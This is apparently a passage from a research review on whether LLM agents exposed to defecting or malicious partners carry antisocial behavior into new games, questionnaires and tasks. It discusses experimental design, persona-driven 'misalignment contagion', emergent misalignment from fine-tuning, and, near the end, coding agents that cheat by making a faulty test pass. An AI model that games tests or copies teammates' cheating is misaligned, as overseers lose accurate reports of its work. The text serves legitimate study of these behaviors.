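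These models evidently didn't share people's caution with changing partners, but the experiment can't show whether the effect of a betrayal carries over to a new partner. It had no scripted defector, and the prompt for changing partners left out the history with particular opponents, so an agent may have had no record of being betrayed. Each result also seems to come from a single run of 100 rounds. Another problem is that Qwen always cooperated. A model that does so in training games or pilot tests may need much stronger exposure to defection before any carry-over could appear.

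None of these three studies randomly assigned agents to meet a defector and then gave them a new partner. The experiment by Hu, Jiang and colleagues described earlier has a more suitable design, because it moved models from groups with scripted cooperators to a game with strangers. Replacing the cooperators with defectors would make it the test needed here. However, its finding of no significant difference overall is easy to overinterpret.

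### How many agents it takes to rule out a carry-over

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Chance produces large differences between small groups, so a small experiment can miss a real carry-over.

Suppose unexposed agents cooperate with a stranger 30% of the time, and exposure lowers this to 20%. An experiment with 50 agents per group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. If it found no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 18 percentage points in each direction, so the data would be compatible with a carry-over that cut cooperation by more than half.

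An equivalence test is the right way to support a claim of no meaningful carry-over. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the smallest carry-over that would matter, here 10 points. They conclude that any carry-over is smaller than that only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

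The required number of agents follows from how much the results vary by chance. If both groups cooperate at a rate p of 30%, the difference between two groups of n agents has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), or √(0.42/n). With 360 agents per group, this is about 3.4 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 times as far, or 5.6 points, on each side of the observed difference. The observed difference must therefore be smaller than about 4.4 points for the interval to fit within the limits. If there is truly no carry-over, this happens 80% of the time, which is the usual target for a test's power. The general formula, for a limit of m, is

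n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)²/m²,

which gives 360 for m = 0.10.

Researchers who only want to rule out a *drop* of 10 points need about 260 agents per group. Ruling out a carry-over of 5 points in either direction takes about 1,440 per group, four times as many as for 10 points in either direction, because halving the limit quadruples the number. If exposure lowered cooperation with the original partner by 60 points, ruling out a 10-point carry-over rules out a transfer ratio above about 1/6.

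A low base rate makes the test misleadingly easy to pass. If unexposed agents cooperate with strangers only 2% of the time, exposure can't lower their cooperation by 10 percentage points, whatever it does to them. Researchers should therefore use a pilot test to find a game in which unexposed agents sometimes cooperate with strangers and sometimes don't.

The formula also assumes that every first move comes from an independent run. In two versions of Tonini and Galke's tournament, each agent made five first moves, and moves by the same agent tend to be alike. If the correlation between them were 0.5, researchers would need 1,080 first moves per group instead of 360 for the same precision. Similarly, copies that all read the same record test B's reaction to only one betrayal, however many copies there are. Varying the wording, the order of the options and the round in which A first defects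 would show whether the result holds more generally.

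## Testing with a different game

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B scores more by defecting even against a stranger, so defection there is hard to interpret. Besides changing the partner, researchers can switch to a game in which an agent that only wants points would act differently from one that has turned antisocial, or to a game in which B's expectations of its partner make no difference.

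The first stage is the same as in the new-partner test. The copies of B then play one round of the new game with a new partner. Another group of copies plays the new game without having met anyone, to show how the model normally plays it.

### Four test games

| Test | What earns B the most points | What unexposed copies must do |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which cooperating always pays more | Cooperating | Cooperate almost every time |
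| Chicken against a partner known to defect | Cooperating (swerving) | Swerve in most runs |
| A one-sided division of money | Keeping everything | Give enough away that their giving could fall |
| The original dilemma with renamed actions | Defecting | Cooperate in some runs and defect in others, under both sets of names |

#### When cooperating always pays more

Suppose B earns 5 points for cooperating with a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with a defector, but only 4 and 1 for defecting. B then loses one point by defecting against a cooperator and two by defecting against a defector, so expecting its partner to defect gives B no reason to do the same. Defection would suggest habit, spite or confusion. Current models cooperated in every round when de Melo and colleagues gave them a game of this kind, so even a few defections by exposed copies would be informative.

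Researchers can check for confusion by asking B what each choice would have earned. A spiteful agent defects to hurt its partner. If the partner cooperates, B's defection lowers the partner's score by 2 points and B's own by 1, so spite should lead B to defect only if B values each point its partner loses at more than half a point of its own. Researchers can change the payoffs so that B's defection no longer hurts the partner. A spiteful agent should then stop defecting, while an agent acting from habit should continue.

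The test cannot detect that an agent has become purely selfish, because such an agent will also cooperate. The result also depends on the instructions. Defecting on a cooperator puts B ahead by 4 points to 3, so an agent told to finish ahead, as in the games of Chang and colleagues, has a reason to defect. The prompt should instead ask the agent to score as many points as it can.

#### Chicken with a known move

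In Chicken, researchers can tell B that its partner has already chosen to drive straight and that there will be only one round. With the payoffs used earlier, swerving gives B 2 points and its partner 7, and driving straight gives both of them 0. Refusing to swerve is worthwhile only if B values each point its partner loses at more than 2/7 of a point of its own, so this test can detect weaker spite than the previous game can. An agent that only dislikes unequal results might also refuse.

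To detect selfishness, researchers can instead tell B that its partner has already swerved. If B drives straight, it gets 7 points instead of 6, and its partner gets 2 instead of 6. If exposed copies drive straight more often than unexposed ones, they have become less willing to give up a point to benefit someone else.

#### Dividing money

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The recipient can't reply and there is no second round, so B, as the divider, has no strategic reason to give anything. The instructions must not tell B to maximise its own points, or unexposed copies will also give nothing and the test won't be able to show whether exposure reduces giving.

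B might still give less because it believes the recipient would have been just as mean in B's place. Choosing a recipient that had nothing to do with the first game makes this less likely.

#### New names for the same actions

Renaming the actions can show whether B is only copying the old word. New names can also change how unexposed copies play, so exposed and unexposed copies must each play under both sets of names. Suppose exposure lowers cooperation from 60% to 40% under the old names, and from 50% to 48% under the new ones. The carry-over shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, so most of it seems to have been copying.

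Models may also be biased towards one name over another. Affonso controlled for this by including two versions of a coordination game that differed in which option favoured which player. Researchers testing B can likewise swap the new names in half of the runs.

### Habits that people carry between games

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, divided into games with different partners. In one version, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, which made cooperation worthwhile. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was higher. Defecting there gained 2 points immediately, and even permanent retaliation would have lost the defector only about 0.4 points on average. Most people in the first version learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect.

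Everyone then played several one-off games. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7% of their money and people from the other version gave 9.5%. Defection had been a best response in that other version, but people who had played it were less generous even in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choices to respond to.

People from the defecting version also expected less of others. They might have given little because they assumed the recipient, who had been through the same first stage, was selfish. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the test online with 237 people and recipients who had not played the first stage. People again gave more after the cooperative version, at 27.4% compared with 16.5%. Differences in mood or earnings don't seem to explain the result either.

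The researchers attribute this carryover to habit. In the original experiment, the effect was concentrated among people who got at least one of three puzzles wrong, each with a tempting but incorrect answer. People who stopped to think seem to have been less affected. But everyone played the first stage, so the experiment can't show whether defecting made people meaner or cooperating made them more generous. It also can't show how long the effect lasts, because the one-off games came straight after the first stage.

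A follow-up experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand makes the Chicken test harder to interpret. People could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person, and those who had played the cooperative version were more likely to do so. Refusing to swerve for a defector also punishes selfishness while lowering the agent's own payoff. If exposed copies refuse more often, they may have become more spiteful or more committed to fairness. The dictator game can help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that has become fairer should not give less to an innocent recipient.

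#### A habit without a betrayal

Carry-over can have causes other than exposure to a defector. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) had students play two games side by side, with a different partner in each, for at least 200 rounds. In one game, the "selfish" action was best for both players, and when pairs played only that game, both players chose it 99.9% of the time.

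When students played this game alongside a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defected in 46% of the dilemma's rounds, compared with 23% when the other game rewarded taking turns and 18% when students played the dilemma alone. The difference between 46% and 23% could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but other pairings of games gave clearer evidence of spillover. If the effect is real, repeating a harmless action made students less cooperative. An experiment with B should therefore include copies that have chosen an action with the same name equally often in a game where it hurt nobody.

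Bednar and colleagues also found that games people play predictably tend to influence how they play games in which their behavior varies. So a game in which nearly everyone cooperates may be the least likely to show a carry-over, even though it gives the clearest evidence of spite.

#### Changed preferences or changed beliefs

*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) measured preferences and beliefs separately. Groups of four students played two identical public goods games at once for 20 rounds. In some groups, one game had a rule that players who contributed too little lost their earnings from that game. Students in these groups also gave 3 to 3.4 tokens more, out of 20, in the game without the rule than students in groups where neither game had it.

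Before and after these rounds, each student stated how much they expected others to give and filled in a table of how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's work. Afterwards, students who had played under a rule expected more from strangers and were also more willing to match what strangers gave, so part of the spillover came from a difference in preferences.

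That difference arose largely because willingness to cooperate fell in the groups without a rule, where contributions had dropped from over 11 tokens to about 5. It changed little in the groups with a rule. Living through the decline apparently made people less cooperative even when the table held their beliefs about others fixed. Fischbacher and Gächter had found no such effect, but they had different students fill in the table before and after playing. Engl and colleagues compared the same people before and after, a more sensitive test. Their students also stayed in one group throughout, so they could not blame the decline on a few bad partners they would never meet again.

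When groups adopted the rule by majority vote, the spillover to the other game shrank to 0.7 tokens and was no longer significant. The researchers could not explain why. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that falling cooperation can change what people want as well as what they expect.

### Estimating a model's preferences

An agent may also choose differently because it has become more or less consistent, even if its preferences haven't changed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated both preferences and consistency from the same choices.

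In a simplified version of their model, an outcome that gives the agent X points and its partner Y points is worth (1 − θ)X + θY to the agent. The altruism weight θ is 0 for an agent that cares only about its own points, and 1/2 for one that cares equally about both players' points. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βq), where q is the option's value. It chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the more valuable option more reliably as β increases.

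Suppose an agent can either take 10 points and leave its partner with nothing, or choose an equal split that gives them 6 points each. In a second choice, the equal split gives them 9 points each. The table shows how often three agents would take the 10 points.

| Agent | θ | β | 10 for itself or 6 each | 10 for itself or 9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 0.3 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Less altruistic | 0.1 | 1 | 95% | 50% |
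| More consistent | 0.3 | 3 | 95% | 0.2% |

An observer who saw only the first choice could not tell whether the agent had become less altruistic or more consistent, but the second choice distinguishes the two. With enough varied choices, researchers can search for the values of θ and β that best explain them all. The full model of Abels and colleagues also includes concern for equality and the environment, a tendency to repeat the previous action, failure to look ahead, and occasional random choices.

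The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model completed fifteen types of choice task, many of which involved dividing money. Ten types were established and the researchers designed the other five. Each model also played three social dilemmas with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism weight of about a half in the choice tasks and close to zero in every dilemma.

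Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the last round of a dilemma, when there is nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers to the choice tasks predicted. A dictator game may therefore measure something that has little influence on how a model plays a dilemma. Even if we know whether B gives less after meeting A, we may not know whether it has become less cooperative in dilemmas.

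Abels and colleagues gave language models 23 personas, ranging from wholly self-interested to wholly concerned with others or the environment, and fitted their own model to each persona's choices in each game. Without refitting, the estimates from one game usually predicted choices in the others at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its persona perfectly. But the prompt included the persona in every game, and differences as large as those between personas should carry over between games more easily than a small shift after a betrayal.

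No agent in this study met a defector in one game and then moved to another, because every game started with a fresh context. The method could test this by estimating θ separately for exposed and unexposed copies. A lower θ among the exposed copies would suggest a change in preferences, while a stronger tendency to repeat the last action would suggest habit. The partner's behavior should be known in advance, as it was here, because Abels and colleagues warn that a mistaken expectation about the partner could look like a preference. They also warn that even their joint estimates don't separate preferences from decision-making with certainty.

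### Does training in one game change play in another?

Piche and colleagues trained models to be greedy, which raised the question of how far greed learned in one game extends to others. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) offers related evidence from models fine-tuned on one matrix game and tested on others. It reports that training on Chicken improved performance in other games on average, but that there was no meaningful transfer in either direction between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, a game in which cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

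Each of these games has one action that is best whatever the partner does. Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma should have improved the models' play in Harmony if it taught them a general skill of finding that action, and worsened it if it taught them to defect everywhere. The results show no sign that learning to play one of these games gives models a general habit of defecting, though they are averages across models, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

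Training can have wider effects when the reward is explicitly moral. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that a model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the training used repeated public goods games. The choice of game seems to determine whether a model learns a narrow rule or something broader, so a failure to transfer from one game doesn't rule out transfer from another.

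These studies show that a model's behavior in one game can carry over to another. But they changed the models' weights, and meeting a defector does not, so they don't show that a single encounter is enough to cause the same effect.

### Limits of changing the game

#### Famous names

A model may recognise a well-known game and play it from memory. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by gradually disguising the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers removed a hint about the equilibrium, replaced the story with a neutral task and rescaled the payoffs. The larger models still cooperated at or near 100% of the time as long as the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

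A test under the familiar names, "Cooperate" and "Defect", might therefore find no carry-over because the model would cooperate regardless. Under the new names, "Circle" and "Square", the same model might defect often even if it had never met a defector. Comparing exposed copies under the new names with unexposed copies under the familiar ones would be a serious mistake.

#### Payoffs in different units

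A new game usually changes the wording and the size of the numbers as well as the incentives. Wording alone can matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation in the same dilemma differed significantly depending on how the persona was written or how the instructions were framed.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change the behavior of an agent that wants points, because every best response stays the same. In the earlier calculation for grim trigger, for example, cooperation was worthwhile if the continuation probability was at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the threshold is (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still 1/2.

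*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in 10,000 ten-round games. Five models each played a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the penalties multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
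| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Each model's cooperation varied by more than chance would explain, although the games were strategically the same. An experimenter who moved Grok from a game with penalties of a few hundredths of a point to one with penalties of several points could easily mistake the effect of the larger penalties for a change in disposition.

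An unexposed control group protects against this mistake, but the effect of exposure might itself depend on the size of the payoffs, as the effect of a persona did. At the two smallest payoff scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 percentage points less when told that it was cooperative than when told that it was selfish. At the larger scales, it cooperated 21 points more. If a betrayal worked similarly, an experiment at one scale could find a carry-over that disappeared or reversed at another. Researchers should therefore repeat each test game with several payoff sizes.

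#### Rates near 0% or 100%

A real change in an agent may be hard to detect in a game where unexposed copies almost always make the same choice. Suppose exposure lowers the log-odds of cooperating by 1, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of defecting. If unexposed copies cooperate 50% of the time, exposed copies will cooperate about 27% of the time. If unexposed copies cooperate 99% of the time, exposed copies will still cooperate about 97% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an experiment would need about 66 copies per group in the first game and about 1,000 per group in the second.

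Average rates can also hide how individual copies behave. Han, Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen and Grok often cooperated or defected throughout a game, so a cooperation rate of 50% may come largely from copies that make the same choice in every round. A small change in disposition might not alter any of those copies' choices.

Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the payoffs. In the game where cooperating always earns more points, they can shrink the loss from defecting from 1 point to a tenth of a point, until unexposed copies sometimes defect. In the dictator game, they can vary how much the recipient gets for each point B gives up. They then compare the payoffs at which exposed and unexposed copies switch choices, which can reveal a change in B even if both groups make the same choice at the original payoffs.

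## Questionnaires given after the game

A questionnaire is simpler than a test game, which needs carefully chosen payoffs and hundreds of copies of B. Researchers only have to ask an agent about itself before and after a game and compare the answers. Chang and colleagues based their case for misalignment contagion on this method. They found that playing with badly behaved agents can change how some models describe themselves. The new answers would be evidence of a lasting change only if they persisted after the game and the models acted as they described themselves.

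### How the experiment worked

The three-player games described earlier last five rounds. All three agents run on the same model, and in each round every player sends one message of under 25 words before choosing its moves.

The system prompt gives each agent a persona. The default persona is a competitive game player who reads the instructions carefully. The benevolent persona also wants to win, but values honesty, cooperation and the well-being of others. The malicious persona is told to win "by any means necessary", to place no value on others' well-being, and to lie if necessary. Some groups had three default players, while mixed groups had one player of each kind. In both, the researchers measured the change in one default player.

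The researchers ran over 3,500 games with four models, but only about 940 were ordinary games, with 120 per model in default-only groups and slightly fewer in mixed groups. In the other games, they tried to prevent the change they had found.

Before the game, after each of its moves and at the end, the agent answered yes/no questions from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2023. The dataset has 1,000 questions for each trait, and the researchers picked 12 traits that seemed relevant to social dilemmas. Six are prosocial, such as agreeableness and a desire to cooperate with copies of itself. Four are antisocial: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain), psychopathy, the belief that the ends justify the means, and willingness to use social engineering (tricking people into giving help or information). The other two concern risk. A trait score is the share of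 answers that match the trait. For example, if an agent gives Machiavellian answers to 10% of the questions before the game and 46% afterwards, its score rises by 36 percentage points.

Answering the questions probably didn't affect the rest of the game. By the last turn, the context averaged between about 1,200 and 1,850 tokens (the word pieces that models read), far too short to hold thousands of questions.

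### Which models changed

The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last two columns subtract the change in default-only groups from the change in mixed groups.

| Model | Machiavellianism, default-only group | Machiavellianism, mixed group | Difference | Difference, average of the four antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | 30 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | 11 | 9 |
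| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |

Only Llama and DeepSeek became clearly more antisocial. In mixed groups, all four of Llama's antisocial scores rose by more than 30 points, and its agreeableness fell by 32. Qwen's scores for Machiavellianism, social engineering and "the ends justify the means" fell, but so did its interest in making allies. The antisocial scores of gpt-oss changed by at most 6 points, and four of its six prosocial scores rose. None of these models is at the frontier today, and the results vary too much to support a guess about how a current model would respond.

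Even DeepSeek became more antisocial only in some respects. In mixed groups, its Machiavellianism score rose by 25 points and its agreeableness score fell by 15, but its score for wanting to cooperate with copies of itself rose by 5.

Random answering could produce part of this pattern. The default agents started with high scores for agreeableness, and an agent that answers at random will score about 50% on every trait. Its high prosocial scores will therefore fall and any low antisocial scores will rise, without any change in its preferences. But this can't explain all of Llama's results. In one set of games where the researchers often repeated the system prompt, Llama's psychopathy score rose by 55 points. Since no score can start below zero, it must have ended at 55% or higher, which is above the level expected from random answering.

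### Was it the game or the company?

The change in a default-only group reflects everything that comes with playing, including the competitive prompt, the chat, the agent's own moves and the experience of losing. Subtracting it from the change in a mixed group leaves the effect of replacing two default players with a benevolent one and a malicious one. That replacement accounts for 30 of the 36 points by which Llama's Machiavellianism score rose and 11 of the 25 points for DeepSeek, so more than half of DeepSeek's rise occurred without a malicious player.

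The researchers chose who played with whom, so selection can't explain Llama's 30-point difference, which is also very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences of 1 or 2 points for Qwen and gpt-oss could easily be due to chance. Chang and colleagues tested whether each change differed from zero but did not report a test of the difference between the two kinds of group.

The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of being betrayed. Default players were competing to win and may have defected on one another, and the benevolent player may have softened the effect of the malicious one. The researchers don't report how often players cooperated, and they pool all the games, even though about a quarter of the ordinary ones used the high-stakes rules described earlier. Readers therefore can't check whether agents changed more in the games where defection was common.

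That check would be worthwhile because Llama agents seem to have differed greatly from one another. In the default-only groups, Llama's willingness to use social engineering rose by an average of 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even though a fall of only 3 points in one of Qwen's scores was significant. With 120 games, the standard deviation of the change across Llama agents must have been more than 25 points, so some agents changed a lot and others hardly at all, although all had the same prompt.

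A conversation can also shift questionnaire answers when nobody is competing. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a symptom questionnaire during a neutral dialogue. Over nine exchanges, four of the five models' scores drifted upwards. GPT OSS was the exception, as it largely was in the games. But *Stable Personas* (2026) found almost no change in models' self-reports between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Chang and colleagues did not include copies with an equally long but uneventful record, so they can't rule out that the conversation itself shifted the answers.

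The paper suggests that the changes occurred partly because the system prompt has less influence in longer conversations. This can't explain why the models differed so much, because Llama had the shortest conversations yet changed the most in mixed groups.

### Retaliation, role or character

Llama's answers are hard to explain as a best response. Agreeing with a psychopathic statement earned the agent no points and did nothing to stop another player from defecting. An agent that had only retaliated against one opponent should have described itself much as it did before the game. The questions were also far broader than the game, so the change wasn't limited to the moves the agent had just practised. These answers are the best argument for the study, which would otherwise be another report that agents retaliate.

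Asking during the conversation also has a practical advantage. *CAPE* (2025), which proposes a way to test models' personalities in context, points out that most personality tests ignore the earlier conversation. An agent working in a team can usually still see that conversation, so a greater willingness to manipulate people would matter for the rest of the task.

But the experiment can't show that anything changed beyond the agent's context, because the agent answered the questions with the whole game still in it. The agent did not meet a new partner, play a new game or start again with a cleared context.

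When the agent answered the questionnaire, its context still contained the instructions to compete for the highest score, so it may have answered as the character it had been playing. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, found that describing a situation in the prompt is enough to change such answers. They gave seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, about 1,000 multiple-choice scenarios per trait. When the prompt described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism than under a neutral prompt. When the job was to lead a reorganisation that would hurt employees, most scored higher. Neither prompt told the models how to answer. When another prompt told them to project a ruthless profile, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than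 70 points.

The competitive prompt alone can't explain how the other players affected Llama, because default players had the same prompt in both kinds of group. But an agent can also infer what kind of situation it is in from other players' lies and threats, and from its own moves. An agent that has retaliated for four rounds has a record of itself defecting, and may describe itself to match. Researchers could test this by showing the same record to a fresh copy and presenting it as a game between other agents. If the copy gives equally dark answers, reading about ruthless behavior is enough to produce them, and the original agent needn't have concluded anything about itself.

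Lower expectations of others could also raise some scores. For example, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) lists the questionnaire statement "Most people are basically good and kind", which a Machiavellian is supposed to disagree with. An agent whose opponent has just lied to it might also disagree, without being any more willing to manipulate others. If Anthropic's questions include similar statements, part of the rise in Machiavellianism is a change in belief.

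The published transcripts look more like targeted retaliation than general hostility. The Llama and gpt-oss agents described earlier turned only on the player that had defected and kept cooperating with the other. In a game of Chicken, a DeepSeek agent even forgave a defection. When Player 1 drove straight in round 1, the agent threatened to do the same, but it accepted an apology and swerved for both players in rounds 2 and 3. After Player 1 drove straight again in round 3, the agent proposed that it and Player 2 both drive straight against Player 1 unless Player 1 committed to swerving. These are only a few excerpts, but they include the two models whose antisocial scores rose the most. An agent can evidently base its treatment of each player on that player's behavior, even if its model, on average, describes itself as more Machiavellian after the game.

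### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their behavior. They gave 11 models four tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, implicit bias, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Some questionnaires asked about broad personality traits, and others asked what the model intended to do in the task. They then calculated the correlation between answers and behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

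The broad traits did not predict behavior. The specific questions did much better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40 outside the implicit-bias task, about the same as for similar questionnaires given to people. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relationship. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to about zero. The models gave similar answers in both set-ups, but behaved differently when the conversation containing the task did not include those answers. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for any questionnaire meant to predict behavior in deployment.

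Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two exceptions, with a correlation of 0.66 across conversations. Llama is also the model that changed most among defecting agents, so this gives Chang and colleagues some support. The support is limited because their questions are closer to the broad traits that predicted nothing, and none of the four tasks was a social dilemma.

A second experiment on Llama 3.3 70B shows that the model can describe itself as having darker traits whether or not its choices change. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity. They chose one set of features by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", and another by comparing the model's activity when it gave antisocial and prosocial answers. They then gave the model a questionnaire on dark traits and 12 scenarios in which it had to say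 how it would act, both scored from 1 to 5.

| Features strengthened | Dark-trait questionnaire | Choices in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Chosen by comparing answers | 3.31 | 2.15 |

The first set changed only what the model reported about itself, while the second also made it choose more exploitative and aggressive actions. Neither set made it more deceptive. Each condition had only five runs, and the scenarios were hypothetical. Still, a higher Machiavellianism score after a game could belong to either row, and we can't tell which from the questionnaire alone.

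Comparisons between models are also discouraging. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions specifically for language models, about habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Each model gave consistent answers, but the average correlation between these answers and human ratings of the models' actual responses was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that all 25 models they tested rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas on which people disagreed.

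These two studies test whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than other models. Chang and colleagues instead need a change in one model's answers to go with a change in its behavior. A questionnaire that ranks models poorly could still detect such a change.

There is some evidence that questionnaires can detect a change in a model's disposition. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training and less harmful after the second, without seeing examples of their own behavior. Across 15 versions, the rank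 correlation between self-ratings and actual harmfulness was 0.79.

The models' self-reports reflected the damage more accurately than the recovery, which they overstated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after retraining, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models. This experiment changed the models' weights, so it doesn't show that self-reports are equally accurate about the effects of a five-round game.

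### Steering with implicit traits

The same doubts apply to the remedy Chang and colleagues propose, steering with implicit traits. Before the game, they identify the traits on which the agent scores above 85%. During the game, they add a system message that repeats the original prompt, and they tell the agent in it that it adheres to one or more statements expressing those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect."

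The researchers compared this with repeating the system prompt alone. The table shows the percentage-point change in Machiavellianism in mixed groups when the researchers intervened at every turn.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt repeated | Prompt and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | +7 | −19 |
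| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Repeating the prompt made three of the models more Machiavellian. The researchers argue that repetition can't preserve a model's implicit good traits because the prompt leaves them out. A simpler explanation is that the agent was repeatedly reminded to be a competitive game player. Repeating the prompt, which contained nothing about the other players, changed Qwen's score by 15 points, more than changing the other players did for Qwen or DeepSeek. The repetition may have affected the answers directly, or by making the agents play more harshly during the game.

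Adding the trait statements mostly reversed the change, but those statements came from the same dataset as the questions used to measure the outcome. An agent that has just read that it adheres to kindness is likely to say yes when asked whether it values kindness. The test is somewhat better for Machiavellianism because no default agent started with an antisocial trait above 85%, so none of the added statements expressed one. The effect spread to other traits, but only in answers to the same kind of question.

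The effect of the statements also seems to depend on constant repetition. When the researchers added them on about half of the turns, Machiavellianism rose by 17 points for Llama and 11 for DeepSeek. When they added them on a quarter of the turns, it rose by 39 and 26 points, no better than with no intervention. The last comparison is uneven because the researchers tested the lower frequency only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But one would expect this pattern if the answers follow whatever text is in the context.

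Earlier work gives reason to doubt that such statements change behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they were no more likely to give in to a user's opinion, which agreeable people tend to do. However, *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which agreeable personas led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Trait statements might therefore work better in games than in other tasks.

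Chang and colleagues report who won the games with interventions, but not who cooperated. For three of the models, the default player won more often with the trait statements than with the repeated prompt alone. For gpt-oss, the default player's win rate fell from 41% to 20%, although none of the trait scores shown differed by more than 4 points between the two conditions. The play had probably changed in some way that the questionnaire did not detect. A win rate also depends on the other two players, so it can't show whether the default player had become kinder.

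The researchers leave open whether interventions change a model's underlying utility function (what it values) or only its surface-level strategy. The trait scores they recorded after every move could help narrow this down. In mixed games where the benevolent player has cooperated throughout, they could check whether a default agent whose Machiavellianism rose after round 2 is more likely to betray that player in round 3. If it defects only against the malicious player, its questionnaire answers have become more antisocial but its treatment of others has not.

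## New tasks, cleared contexts and handovers

Chang and colleagues questioned each agent with the whole game still in its context. Vaid gave some agents a new task and started others fresh with only a predecessor's notes. These tests are part of a series of 17 experiments on coding agents. Vaid preregistered all of them, fixing the design and analysis in writing before running them.

The cheating in these experiments differs from defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where A's defection lowers B's score and B may defect to protect itself or to punish A. A coding agent loses nothing when a teammate cheats, and copying the cheat doesn't affect the teammate, so retaliation can't explain why cheating spreads. The agent is responding to what it thinks will be accepted, and its best response is the submission most likely to be accepted.

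### A test that only a cheat can pass

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected wrong answer.

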